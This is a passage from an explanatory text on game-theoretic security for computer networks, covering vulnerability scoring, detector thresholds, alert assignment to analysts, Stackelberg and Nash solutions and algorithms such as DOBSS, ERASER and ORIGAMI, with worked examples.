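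In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) compared four scoring systems, including EPSS, on 600 Microsoft flaws and found very little agreement. Fewer than 20% of the known exploited flaws they studied had ever scored above 50% on EPSS before being added to the catalogue of such flaws. A good forecast of a rare event should seldom exceed 50%, so this is only limited evidence against EPSS, but it does show that a low EPSS score is no reason to leave a host unwatched.

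Fewer scores are also becoming available. NVD stopped producing version 2 scores, the kind Chowdhary and colleagues use, in July 2022. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April 2026 it would no longer add details to every flaw in the database, because submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. According to SecurityWeek, it now gives priority to known exploited flaws, software used by federal agencies and critical software. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own score when the submitter has already provided one. A defender who builds a payoff table from NVD will therefore find that some scores are missing and the rest come from many assessors.

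CVSS is better used as one input to a judgement about each host. The defender can first estimate the loss if an intruder takes full control of the host, then use a flaw's impact score to decide whether that flaw allows full control or something less.

### Measured detection rates and monitoring costs

Detection rates are easier to measure. Laszka and colleagues built a simple detector from a public collection of system-call traces, which record the requests that programs make to the operating system. The detector learned short sequences of calls from 833 normal traces, then flagged any new trace in which the share of unfamiliar sequences exceeded a threshold. They tested it on 4,373 other normal traces and 747 traces of attacks, such as password guessing. Each threshold gave one pair of error rates, so varying the threshold produced a curve of trade-offs between missed attacks and false alarms.

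A curve like this can be used directly in a game, but it describes only the attacks in the collection. An intruder who knows how the detector works may be able to lower the detection rate by imitating normal sequences. Chowdhary and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a monitored attack is always caught.

Monitoring costs can be measured in their own units, such as the extra processor time that Houssel and colleagues recorded. For a later version of the cloud model, presented in *General Sum Markov Games for Strategic Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats*, Sengupta, Kambhampati and colleagues (2019) simulated a network to measure how much each detector reduced the quality of service. The defender still has to decide how many units of loss to assign to a slower service, because no experiment can determine that.

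### False alarms as a budget

A laboratory detection rate counts an attack as caught when the detector raises an alert, but in practice someone also has to read the alert. Schlenker and colleagues recall that in the 2013 breach of the retailer Target, the detectors raised alarms but the staff missed them among all the others.

Suppose a network produces 5,000 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to investigate. Ten analysts working eight-hour shifts can handle 480 of them, or 9.6%. If the detectors flag 90% of attacks and the analysts pick alerts at random, they catch 8.6% of attacks. If looser detection rules flagged 95% of attacks but doubled the number of alerts, the analysts would catch 4.6%.

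Morin and Moore describe the usual practice as investigating as many alerts as the staff can manage and ignoring the rest. They propose allocating the work by expected cost instead.

One way to put this limit into a game is to rule out placements that would produce too many false alarms. Lin and colleagues do this by capping the probability that at least one detector raises a false alarm. If the detectors err independently, and detector i has false-alarm probability pᵢ, the condition is

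1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≤ the cap.

If the defender caps the chance of at least one false alarm at 10%, and each detector independently has a 2% chance of one, the defender can run five detectors (9.6%) but not six (11.4%). Lin and colleagues add similar limits on deployment cost and on the load on the server processing the data. Because the limits account for these factors, the payoffs include only the results of attacks.

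### Making the detection threshold part of the strategy

The defender can also choose how sensitive each detector is. Laszka and colleagues drop the question of placement, give every system a detector, and make the thresholds the defender's strategy. A threshold for system s fixes the probability f(s) that its detector misses an attack. It also fixes the false-alarm rate FP(s), which rises as f(s) falls. The attacker knows the thresholds and attacks any set A of systems, causing damage D(A) if no detector in the set raises an alarm. The defender's loss is

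D(A) × (product of f(s) over the systems in A) + (sum of C(s) × FP(s) over all systems),

where C(s) is the cost of investigating false alarms on system s. The attacker's payoff is the first term alone.

Suppose two hosts are worth 10 and 5. If both detectors miss 20% of attacks, the expected damage is 2 on the first host and 1 on the second. The attacker will choose the first, so the defender can let the second detector miss 40% of attacks without increasing the worst-case damage, which avoids many false alarms. Attacking both hosts doesn't help the attacker, because the expected damage is 15 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.2. Laszka and colleagues prove more generally that, with optimal thresholds, every system belongs to at least one of the attacker's best sets of targets. Otherwise, its detector would be more sensitive than necessary.

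The tests of the method covered two cases, both using the error curves from the system-call traces. In a network of three systems, using the best single threshold for all detectors gave the defender a loss at least 8% higher than using the method's thresholds, which can differ between detectors. In the water network, with 168 pipes and 18 sensors, the loss was at least 18% higher. Tuning each detector without considering the others also did worse than the method.

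These gains are probably real, but their exact size is less certain. Finding the attacker's best set of systems is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. The water study therefore assumes an attacker who adds one system at a time while the payoff keeps rising. In random tests with up to ten sensors, this shortcut found the best attack at least 94.9% of the time, but its worst result was only about 75% as damaging as the best attack. An attacker who searches harder might do more damage than the reported losses.

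### Assigning alerts to analysts

Even well-chosen thresholds may leave more alerts than analysts can read. Schlenker and colleagues treat the choice of which alerts to investigate as a separate game. They developed it with experts from the US Air Force, whose networks generate millions of alerts a day. Automatic screening removes most of these, but thousands remain. If analysts always start with the most important systems, an attacker can keep to the less important ones, which is the same weakness a fixed placement has.

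The model groups alerts by the system they come from and their severity. Each type of attack has a known chance of triggering an alert of each severity. For example, a denial-of-service attack might produce a high-severity alert 80% of the time, a medium one 15% of the time and a low one 5% of the time. A pure strategy for the defender sets how many alerts each analyst takes from each group, within the time available in a shift. Alerts in a group look alike, so if analysts investigate 20 of the 200 in a group, an alert caused by an attack has a 10% chance of being investigated. The model multiplies this by the analyst's skill against that type of attack.

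Calculating only the average number of alerts per analyst makes the program much smaller, but the answer may be impossible to carry out. If each alert takes an analyst 0.4 of a shift, the smaller program allows an average of 2.5 alerts per shift, but the analyst can finish at most two, so no random mixture of real schedules averages 2.5. Schlenker and colleagues prove that this makes the optimal strategy NP-hard to compute. The problem becomes easy if each analyst takes the same time on every type of alert. For the general case, they offer a heuristic that came within 1% of their full search on small games and solved games with 14 analysts in under a minute.

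In simulations with 20 systems, ten analysts and four types of alert, the game-theoretic heuristic gave the defender an average loss of 7.52, compared with 9.09 for taking the highest-priority alerts first and 9.65 for choosing at random. The comparison favours the heuristic because the simulated attacker behaves exactly as the heuristic assumes. The losses were also random numbers rather than Air Force data. The 17% improvement over the priority rule is a reason to try the heuristic, but it doesn't predict the improvement in practice. The model also takes the number of alerts in each group from historical averages. An attacker who can set off harmless alerts in bulk could raise that number and lower the chance that anyone investigates the real alert.

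### A zero-sum table that rewards an idle attacker

Schlenker and colleagues can keep their game zero-sum because the analysts' time limits what the defender can do and never appears in the payoffs. Chowdhary and colleagues instead subtract the cost of monitoring from the defender's payoff. Their table for one stage of an attack, in which the intruder can go for the web server or the file server, shows what this can do. As losses to the defender, the entries are:

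| Defender monitors | Attacker does nothing | Attack on web server | Attack on file server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Web server | 2 | −5 | 10 |
| File server | 3 | 10 | −7 |

Monitoring costs 2 on the web server and 3 on the file server. The defender gains an attack's impact by catching it. An attack on the web server has an impact of 7, so catching one is worth 7 − 2 = 5 after subtracting the monitoring cost.

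Chowdhary and colleagues use the table as part of a multi-stage model, but it can also stand alone as a one-shot game. Let w and f be the probabilities of monitoring the web server and the file server. The expected losses are:

- 2w + 3f if the attacker does nothing
- 7 − 12w + 3f from an attack on the web server
- 10 − 17f from an attack on the file server.

Setting the first two losses equal gives w = 0.50. Setting the first and third equal then gives f = 0.45, which leaves a probability of 0.05 for monitoring nothing. At these probabilities, all three losses are 2.35.

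The attacker's probabilities must make the defender's three options equally good. Compared with monitoring nothing, monitoring the web server costs the defender 2 when the attacker is idle and saves 12 when the attacker attacks it. The attacker must therefore be idle six times as often as they attack the web server. With the same comparison for the file server, we find that the attacker is idle 73% of the time, attacks the web server 12% and attacks the file server 15%. These probabilities guarantee the attacker 2.35, which confirms that both strategies are optimal.

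The prediction that an intruder stays idle almost three quarters of the time is strange. Against the defender's best strategy, idling earns the attacker 0.50 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 = 2.35, which is the defender's average monitoring cost.

Crediting the attacker with this cost can change the attacker's best action only if the credit differs between actions, as it does in this table. When the defender monitors the web server, the attacker gets a credit of 2 for doing nothing or for attacking the web server, but not for attacking the file server. By the rule that Chowdhary and colleagues use elsewhere in the table, that last entry should be 12, not 10. With 12 there, the defender should always monitor, half the time on each server, and loses 2.5. A defender who kept the original strategy would lose 3.35 to an attack on the file server. In this corrected game, the attacker can be idle anywhere from 0%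 to 71% of the time without earning less. Removing the credit from the attacker's payoffs altogether gives the same equilibria, so the 73% figure results from the uneven credit.

The attacker may still choose to idle after this correction because the table also sets a caught attacker's loss equal to a successful attacker's gain. If each server is monitored half the time, the average payoff from an attack is zero. The size of the loss also follows from the zero-sum assumption, because the defender counts a catch as a large gain and the attacker must lose the same amount. A real intruder might lose only some time or a single exploit.

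One repair is to replace the monitoring cost with a hard budget. Suppose the defender can run only one detector, and a caught attack counts as zero for both players. The only nonzero payoffs then come from missed attacks, which do damage of 7 on the web server and 10 on the file server. The defender monitors the web server 41% of the time and the file server 59% of the time, and loses 4.12 on average. The attacker always attacks. The game is still zero-sum, so the linear programs for one-shot games apply.

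The other repair is to use general-sum payoffs, which count the monitoring cost in the defender's losses but not in the attacker's gains. Laszka and colleagues treat false-alarm costs this way, and Sengupta and colleagues do the same for lost quality of service because the attacker doesn't care about it. If a caught attack again does no damage and the attacker loses nothing, the coverage is the same 41% and 59%. The defender now loses 6.71, of which 4.12 is damage and 2.59 is monitoring cost. General-sum payoffs also let the modeller choose how much a caught attacker loses, but that is one more number to estimate, and usually the one the defender knows least about.

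The frequency of attacks also matters when monitoring has a cost, because the defender pays that cost every time but suffers damage only when an attack comes. Without a detector, the attacker would attack the file server and cause a loss of 10, so this coverage saves 5.88 per attack. Its average cost is 2.59, so it is worthwhile only if an attacker turns up on at least 44% of the occasions when the defender monitors. For a network that sees one serious attack in a hundred days, daily costs of 2 and 3 would make monitoring look worthless. A defender who can't estimate how often attacks come is better off with a hard budget, because the best way to use a fixed number of detectors doesn't depend on that frequency.

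## Allowing for an attacker who learns the defender's probabilities

An intruder who scouts a network for weeks may learn how often each detector runs. In a zero-sum game this does not hurt a defender who plays the minimax strategy, because the minimax guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the probabilities. When the payoffs are not exactly opposed, for example because the intruder wants something other than maximum damage, the attacker's knowledge can change the result, sometimes in the defender's favor.

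In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds after seeing it. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued in 1934 that a firm can gain by committing to a production level before its rival chooses. In a security game, the defender commits first to a mixed strategy, and the attacker picks a target after learning the probabilities.

### The strong Stackelberg equilibrium

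The following game has two targets and one detector. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first, then the attacker's, and in this table each player prefers a higher payoff.

| Defender covers | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 4, −3 | −1, 1 |
| Target 2 | −5, 5 | 2, −1 |

If the defender covers target 1 with probability p, the attacker expects 5 − 8p from target 1 and 2p − 1 from target 2. At p = 0.6, both equal 0.2. Below 0.6 the attacker prefers target 1, which gives the defender 9p − 5. Above 0.6 the attacker prefers target 2, which gives the defender 2 − 3p. At 0.6 the defender gets 0.4 from an attack on target 1 and 0.2 from an attack on target 2.

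The defender would therefore like to choose 0.6 and have the attacker pick target 1. The usual solution concept, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that this happens. As Sinha and colleagues define it, a coverage C and a target t form such an equilibrium if they meet three conditions:

- No other target gives the attacker more than t does against C.
- If several targets tie for the attacker's best, t is the one the defender likes most.
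- No other coverage gives the defender more, once the attacker has responded to it by the same two rules.

The word "strong" refers to the tie-breaking rule. Without it, the example has no best strategy for the defender. The defender earns 0.31 with coverage of 0.59 and 0.391 with coverage of 0.599, and can always do a little better by moving closer to 0.6. But at 0.6 itself, the attacker might switch to target 2.

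### One linear program for each target

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the best strategy for a defender to commit to in any two-player game written out as a table. The attacker's choice depends on the defender's strategy, so their method fixes each possible attacker choice in turn and finds the defender's best strategy among those that make that choice rational.

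Let D(i, j) and A(i, j) be the defender's and attacker's payoffs when the defender uses placement i and the attacker attacks target j. The program for target j is:

- maximise Σᵢ x(i) D(i, j)
- subject to Σᵢ x(i) A(i, j) ≥ Σᵢ x(i) A(i, k) for every other target k
- with Σᵢ x(i) = 1 and every x(i) ≥ 0.

In the example, the program for target 1 allows any p up to 0.6 and returns 0.4. The program for target 2 allows any p from 0.6 upwards and returns 0.2. The defender takes the better of the two. If no defender strategy makes a target the attacker's best choice, that target's program has no solution and the defender ignores it.

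Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, merge these programs into one, with a variable z(i, j) for every pair of placement i and target j. The variable can be read as the probability that the defender draws that pair, installs the placement and tells the attacker to attack the target. The constraints ensure that the attacker never gains by disobeying. For each target j, the values z(i, j), rescaled to add up to 1, satisfy the constraints of the separate program for j. The merged objective is therefore a weighted average of objective values from the separate programs, and its maximum equals the largest of their maxima.

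### Why commitment earns more

If the players choose simultaneously, the defender again covers target 1 with probability 0.6, because only that value keeps the attacker willing to randomise. The attacker must also keep the defender willing to randomise. Covering target 1 instead of target 2 gains the defender 9 when the attack is on target 1 and loses 3 when it is on target 2, so the attacker must choose target 2 three times as often as target 1, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The defender's expected payoff is then 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.25.

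The defender plays the same strategy in both solutions, and the attacker earns 0.2 in both. The gap between 0.4 and 0.25 comes entirely from which target is attacked. Commitment moves three quarters of the attacks from target 2 to target 1, where each is worth 0.2 more to the defender.

The attacker can't always attack target 1 in a Nash equilibrium, because the defender would respond by always covering it and collecting 4, and the attacker would then switch to target 2. A committed defender has given up that response, but if all the attacks go to target 1, it would still gain by secretly covering that target more often. The commitment is therefore credible only if the attacker can see, over time, that the defender keeps to it.

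Commitment never earns the defender less than a Nash equilibrium does, because the defender can always commit to their Nash strategy. The attacker's Nash strategy is still a best response to it, and the tie-breaking rule selects a response at least as good for the defender.

In other kinds of games, commitment can also change the leader's strategy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which one action always earns the leader 1 more than the other. A leader who moves at the same time as the follower always chooses the better action and earns 1. A leader who commits to playing the worse action half the time gets the follower to choose an action that is better for the leader, and earns 2.5.

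### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the defender's minimax strategy, which is also a Nash strategy, remains the best commitment when the attacker learns the probabilities. The minimax program already minimizes the expected loss from the most damaging attack, which is the one an informed attacker would choose. If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, they are equally bad for the defender, so it doesn't matter which one the attacker picks. The coverage of 0.625 and 0.375 in the three-host game therefore needs no change.

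### When a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy

A defender often can't tell whether an attacker has been watching. If the best commitment were a poor strategy against an attacker who hadn't, the defender would have to guess. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a large class of security games no guess is necessary. (Yin, Korzhyk and colleagues (2010), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, had presented the work at a conference the year before.)

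The proof starts from the fact that, in any security game where the attacker picks one target, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff. This is because replacing the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's makes the game zero-sum without changing the defender's Nash strategies. The defender's incentive to cover a target is the probability of an attack there multiplied by the benefit of coverage. The new payoffs change the benefits, but adjusting the attack probabilities can offset this. In the two-target game, attack probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 become 0.2 and 0.8, and the defender's coverage stays at 0.6.

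The defender's Nash coverage therefore depends on the attacker's payoffs, not the defender's. Suppose the intruder in the three-host game is a fraudster who wants to send false invoices from company accounts, and values the mail server at 10, the database at 6 and the test machine at 3. The defender's losses are still 10 for the database, 6 for the mail server and 3 for the test machine. The Nash coverage is now 0.625 for the mail server and 0.375 for the database, the reverse of the earlier coverage, even though the defender still has most to lose from the database.

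Nash equilibria in these games are also interchangeable. A defender's strategy from one equilibrium and an attacker's from another still form an equilibrium, so the defender doesn't need to guess which one the attacker has in mind. (The defender's payoff may differ between them, though the attacker's doesn't.)

A Stackelberg strategy also holds the attacker to the lowest possible payoff, E. To see why, suppose it doesn't, and the attacker gets more than E from some set of equally attractive targets. Any strategy that holds the attacker to E must cover each of those targets more heavily. The defender could start from such a strategy and lower the coverage of only those targets until each is worth slightly more than E to the attacker. The attacker would then attack one of them, and each would still have more coverage than under the supposed Stackelberg strategy. The defender would therefore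 be better off, so the supposed Stackelberg strategy wasn't the best commitment.

The argument requires that the defender can lower the coverage of some targets without affecting others. Korzhyk and colleagues state this as a condition on schedules, which are the sets of targets that one resource can cover at once. If a resource can cover a set of targets, it must also be able to cover any subset of them. Detectors that each watch one host meet the condition automatically. A network detector that sees all traffic to several hosts meets it only if the defender can make it ignore some of them.

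Their counterexample has four targets and one resource, which can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. Both players again want large payoffs.

| Payoff | Target 1 | Target 2 | Targets 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, covered / uncovered | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 | 1 / 0 |
| Attacker, covered / uncovered | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |

The defender wants the attack to fall on target 1. With coverage c of the first pair, target 1 is worth 5 − 3c to the attacker and target 2 is worth 4 − c, so the attacker stays with target 1 up to c = 0.5. The best commitment is c = 0.5, which gives the defender 9.5. The defender spends the other half of the time covering targets that won't be attacked, only to keep target 1 attractive. Without commitment, the defender would rather cover the first pair all the time, so the attacker takes target 2 and the defender gets −2.

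If the resource could cover target 2 alone, the defender would always cover target 2 and cover target 1 two thirds of the time. The attacker would get 3 from attacking either target, which is the lowest possible, and the best commitment, now worth 9.67, would also be a Nash strategy. However, the defender must actually be able to use the smaller schedule. An air marshal who flies a whole tour can leave one of its flights uncovered only by being prepared not to intervene if that flight is hijacked.

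The equivalence can also fail when the attacker hits several targets at once, even if each detector watches a single host. In one example from Korzhyk and colleagues, with the defender's payoffs written here as losses, the attacker attacks two of three targets and the defender has one detector. An attack on target 1 gives the defender a loss of 11 and the attacker a gain of 3, which fall to 10 and 1 if the detector is there. An attack on target 2 or 3 gives the defender a loss of 3 and the attacker a gain of 2, which both fall to 0 if the detector is there.

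- If the attacker knows the probabilities, the defender covers target 1 two thirds of the time to make it less attractive. The attacks fall on the other two, and the defender loses 5.
- If the players choose simultaneously, coverage can't deter anyone, and a detector on target 1 saves only 1. The defender never covers it, the attacker always attacks it, and the defender loses 12.5.

In this example, the defender loses much more by wrongly assuming that the attacker doesn't know the probabilities than by wrongly assuming that he does. A defender who plays the Stackelberg strategy against the attacks of the Nash equilibrium loses 12.83, only 0.33 more than necessary. One who plays the Nash strategy against an attacker who knows the probabilities loses 12.5 instead of 5. The Stackelberg strategy is therefore better even if there is only a 5% chance that the attacker knows them.

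Korzhyk and colleagues also measured how often the equivalence fails by generating 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With one attack at a time and schedules of two or three targets that break the condition, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and in none when there were many schedules. Failures were much more frequent with two or three simultaneous attacks. An intruder who can attack two hosts before the defender draws again counts as making simultaneous attacks, so the modeller should check whether this is possible before relying on the equivalence.

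### Several types of attacker

A defender rarely knows what an intruder wants. *Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues, describes the standard way to model this, which is to assume several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs. The defender knows only how likely each type is.

Suppose the attacker in the three-host game is either a thief, who values the hosts as the defender does, or a spammer, who only ever attacks the mail server. Let s be the probability of a spammer and c the coverage of the database, with the rest of the detector's time on the mail server. A spammer causes an expected loss of 6c. As long as c is at most 0.625, a thief attacks the database and causes a loss of 10(1 − c). The average is

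6sc + 10(1 − s)(1 − c).

If fewer than 62.5% of attackers are spammers, the defender's average loss falls as c rises, and the coverage of 0.625 and 0.375 remains the best. Above 62.5%, the defender should leave the detector on the mail server permanently, even though the occasional thief will get the database. With 70% spammers, this reduces the average loss from 3.75 to 3.

Solving one linear program per target becomes slow when there are several attacker types, because each type may attack a different target and the defender needs a program for every combination of targets. With ten targets, five types give 100,000 combinations and ten types give ten billion. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem is NP-hard, and according to Korzhyk and colleagues, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a good approximation unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

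DOBSS, the solver behind the Los Angeles airport system, avoids listing the combinations. It gives each type θ and target j a variable q(θ, j), which is 1 if that type attacks that target and 0 otherwise. If Aθ(x, j) is the type's expected payoff from the target and a(θ) is the most the type can get, the key constraint is

0 ≤ a(θ) − Aθ(x, j) ≤ M(1 − q(θ, j)),

where M is a very large number. The left half makes a(θ) at least as large as the payoff from every target. When q(θ, j) is 1, the right half forces the two to be equal, so each type can only attack a target that is best for it. When q(θ, j) is 0, M is so large that the right half has no effect. Five types and ten targets need only 50 of these yes-or-no variables. The solver may still have to try a great many settings in the worst case, but it can usually discard most of them without examining each one. DOBSS also needs a variable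 for every placement, which is why Tambe and colleagues could not use it for air marshals, who have far too many possible schedules.

With several attacker types, a Nash equilibrium may be easier to compute than a Stackelberg strategy. *Catcher-Evader Games* (2016) proves that computing a Stackelberg strategy is NP-hard in a family that includes these games, and gives an algorithm for Nash equilibrium that does well in experiments. For games given as ordinary payoff tables, the Stackelberg strategy is easier to compute, since it takes only a few linear programs. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game in that form is PPAD-complete, which is strong evidence that no efficient method exists.

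Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, asks whether a Bayes-Nash equilibrium can always be computed in polynomial time in security games with several attacker types. Such an equilibrium gives the defender and each attacker type a strategy that none of them would gain by changing alone. The question is about the simplest version, in which each resource can cover any one target and the input lists all the targets, types and payoffs explicitly. Conitzer and colleagues have an algorithm that seems fast, but they can't prove that it always is. A similar algorithm does run in polynomial time when there is one type of attacker with several simultaneous attacks. Conitzer first wrote up the question for a research programme in 2015, and it appears to be still open in December 2026.

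The 2026 version also covers interchangeability, which *Catcher-Evader Games* lists among its proved results. Conitzer writes more cautiously that it appears to hold in generic games (those without coincidental ties between payoffs) and cites a 2026 manuscript by the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra.

### Relying on favourable ties

In the game with the fraudster, the attacker expects 3.75 from attacking either the database or the mail server when the defender covers the database with probability 0.375 and the mail server with probability 0.625. The defender's expected loss is 2.25 for an attack on the mail server and 6.25 for one on the database. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium puts this loss at 2.25, which is correct only if the attacker chooses the mail server.

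The usual defence of this assumption is that the defender can break the tie. Moving one percentage point of coverage from the mail server to the database makes the mail server worth 3.85 to the attacker and the database 3.69, so the attacker strictly prefers the mail server. The defender then loses 2.31, only slightly more than under the assumption. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved that for almost all payoff tables the defender can use such shifts to get as close as they like to the payoff calculated under the assumption, even if the attacker breaks every tie against them.

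In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) call a commitment unstable if the attacker has another best response that is worse for the defender. They prove that if the attacker's payoffs are fixed and the defender's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the defender has a single best commitment, which is either a pure strategy or an unstable mixed strategy.

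The defender's mixed strategies fall into regions according to which target the attacker prefers. Within a region, the defender's expected payoff is a weighted sum of the defender's probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. A corner that isn't a pure strategy must lie on the border with another region, where the attacker is indifferent between two targets. The defender would be indifferent between them only by coincidence.

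The problem doesn't arise in zero-sum games, because there the defender's indifference is no coincidence. Security games don't strictly meet the theorem's assumptions, since each column of the defender's table contains only two different numbers, but the theorem's conclusion still holds in both the two-target game and the fraudster game.

Bulinski and colleagues also bound the probability that the danger is small. If the defender's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and has a gap of at most Δ between the good and bad responses is at most a constant times Δ/W. A mixed commitment with a negligible gap is therefore unlikely in a game of a given size with widely spread payoffs.

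A tiny shift in coverage breaks an exact tie but doesn't protect against an error in the estimated payoffs. If the fraudster values the mail server at 9.5 instead of 10, a shift of one percentage point is too small. The fraudster then expects 3.66 from attacking the mail server and 3.69 from attacking the database, so they attack the database and the defender loses 6.15. A shift of five points increases the defender's loss to 2.55 when the estimate is right, but it keeps the fraudster on the mail server as long as they value it at more than about 8.1.

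Bulinski and colleagues recommend methods that build in such a margin by assuming the attacker may choose any target that is nearly best for them, and planning for the one that is worst for the defender. They add that these methods don't scale to large games.

The defender could also ignore the attacker's payoffs and use the minimax coverage for their own losses, 0.625 on the database and 0.375 on the mail server. This guarantees an expected loss of at most 3.75 whatever the attacker wants. The five-point shift gives an expected loss of 2.55 if the attacker chooses the mail server and 5.75 if they choose the database, so it is better only if the chance of an attack on the database is below 37.5%. A defender with little evidence about intruders' motives should probably prefer the minimax coverage.

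### An attacker who watches for a limited time

Full knowledge of the probabilities is an extreme assumption, because watching the defender takes time and risks detection. In *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, An, Kempe and colleagues model an attacker who sees only a few of the defender's draws. The attacker starts with a belief about the defender's strategy, updates it by Bayes' rule after each draw, and then attacks the target that looks best. With one detector and n hosts, an attacker who initially considers all strategies equally likely and then sees the detector on a host in o of τ draws estimates that host's coverage probability as (o + 1)/(τ + n).

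More surveillance by the attacker can help the defender, even in a zero-sum game. An and colleagues give an example with one detector and two targets worth 1 and 0.99. After one observation, the attacker always attacks the target where they didn't see the detector. The defender's best strategy is then near-equal coverage, with an expected loss of 0.497, the same as against an attacker who knows the probabilities exactly. After two observations, the attacker may have seen the detector once on each target. If so, they believe the coverage is equal and attack the target worth 1. The defender can therefore cover that target about 61% of the time, which lowers the expected loss to 0.469.

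The defender needs to know how long the attacker watched to get that gain. An attacker who knows the probabilities responds to the same 61% coverage by attacking the other target, and the defender loses 0.60.

In tests on random games with five targets, one detector and payoffs from −100 to 100, the defender did much better by planning for the attacker's limited surveillance. Against an attacker who made five observations, the defender earned 35.9 less with the Stackelberg strategy than with the strategy designed for five. Misjudging the number of observations did less harm, and overestimating it was safer than underestimating it. When the attacker made five, planning for ten lowered the defender's payoff by 8.2, and planning for one lowered it by 23.4. An and colleagues found similar gains with the payoffs from the Los Angeles airport system.

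These gains depend heavily on the attacker's initial beliefs, which the model assumes the defender knows. In the random games, the attacker initially expects equal coverage of all five targets and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on 55 earlier observations. Even ten real observations barely change it, so the defender can predict the attack almost entirely from the payoffs. The gains shrink when the attacker's initial belief is instead based on the Stackelberg strategy of a zero-sum version of the game. As the number of observations grows, the defender's best strategy approaches the Stackelberg strategy. The Stackelberg strategy is therefore the natural choice against an intruder who has been inside the network for months.

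## Solving games with very many placements or attack routes

The defender's linear program has a variable for every placement, and the number of placements grows quickly with the size of the network. There are 15,504 ways to put five detectors on 20 hosts and 75,287,520 ways to put them on 100. With 100 targets, the larger game's table of losses has about 7.5 billion entries. Fixed sensors that can point in different directions cause the same problem; the ten sensors in the earlier example have more than a million joint settings. The attacker's options can also multiply, because a route is a sequence of choices. Sinha and colleagues mention a passenger-screening game in which the defender has more than 10³³ pure strategies and a road-network game in which the attacker has about 10¹⁸. No computer can store tables of that size, so a practical method has to find the strategy without building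 the whole table.

### One number for each host

In many security games, the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a detector covers it. Two mixed strategies with the same coverage probabilities are then equally good, so the defender can optimise those probabilities directly. For five detectors on 100 hosts, that means choosing 100 probabilities that add up to 5.

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, built several algorithms on this idea. ERASER finds a strong Stackelberg equilibrium with one program. Let c(t) be the coverage of target t, let a(t) be 1 if the attacker chooses t and 0 otherwise, and let D(c, t) and A(c, t) be the defender's and attacker's expected payoffs from an attack on t. With k detectors, the program is:

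- maximise d
- subject to Σ c(t) ≤ k, with every c(t) between 0 and 1
- Σ a(t) = 1, with every a(t) equal to 0 or 1
- d − D(c, t) ≤ M(1 − a(t)) for every target t
- 0 ≤ g − A(c, t) ≤ M(1 − a(t)) for every target t.

The second-to-last constraint makes d the defender's payoff from the chosen target. The last constraint makes the attacker choose a best response, using a very large number M as in DOBSS.

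ORIGAMI is faster and needs no solver, but it requires that covering the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. It minimizes the attacker's best payoff with the available detectors. It first covers the target that is most attractive when uncovered until the next one is equally attractive, then covers both until they match the third, and so on. The following four-target game with two detectors comes from Sinha and colleagues, with the defender's payoffs rewritten as losses.

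| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's payoff, uncovered / covered | 1 / −1 | 2 / −4 | 4 / −4 | 10 / −5 |
| Defender's loss, uncovered / covered | 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 |

ORIGAMI goes through these steps:

| Attacker's best payoff | Coverage of target 4 | Target 3 | Target 2 | Target 1 | Detectors used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
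| 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The detectors run out when the attacker's payoff reaches 0. The algorithm also stops if any target reaches full coverage, because the defender can't make that target less attractive. The calculation never uses the defender's losses. To do better, the defender would need more coverage on the target the attacker chooses, but that coverage would have to come from another target, and the attacker would switch to that one.

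All four targets are now equally good for the attacker, but the defender loses an average of 0.5 from an attack on target 1 and 4.67 from an attack on target 4. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes the attacker chooses target 1, so a defender who uses this answer should lower that target's coverage slightly to make the attacker prefer it.

On random games with 20 targets and five resources, Kiekintveld and colleagues found that DOBSS took 4.68 minutes and ERASER took 0.002 seconds. With 3,000 targets and 25 resources, which allow more than 10⁶⁰ placements, ERASER took 13.3 minutes and ORIGAMI took seconds. In a single trial with a million targets and 10,000 resources, ORIGAMI finished in about an hour and a half on a machine with 2 GB of memory.

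### Turning coverage into placements

A defender can't install five sixths of a detector, so the coverage probabilities have to become a distribution over real placements. With two detectors, the three-host example calls for coverage of 5/6 on the database, 13/18 on the mail server and 4/9 on the test machine. Number the hosts in that order and let p₁₂ be the probability of placing the detectors on hosts 1 and 2, and so on. Then:

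- p₁₂ + p₁₃ = 5/6
- p₁₂ + p₂₃ = 13/18
- p₁₃ + p₂₃ = 4/9.

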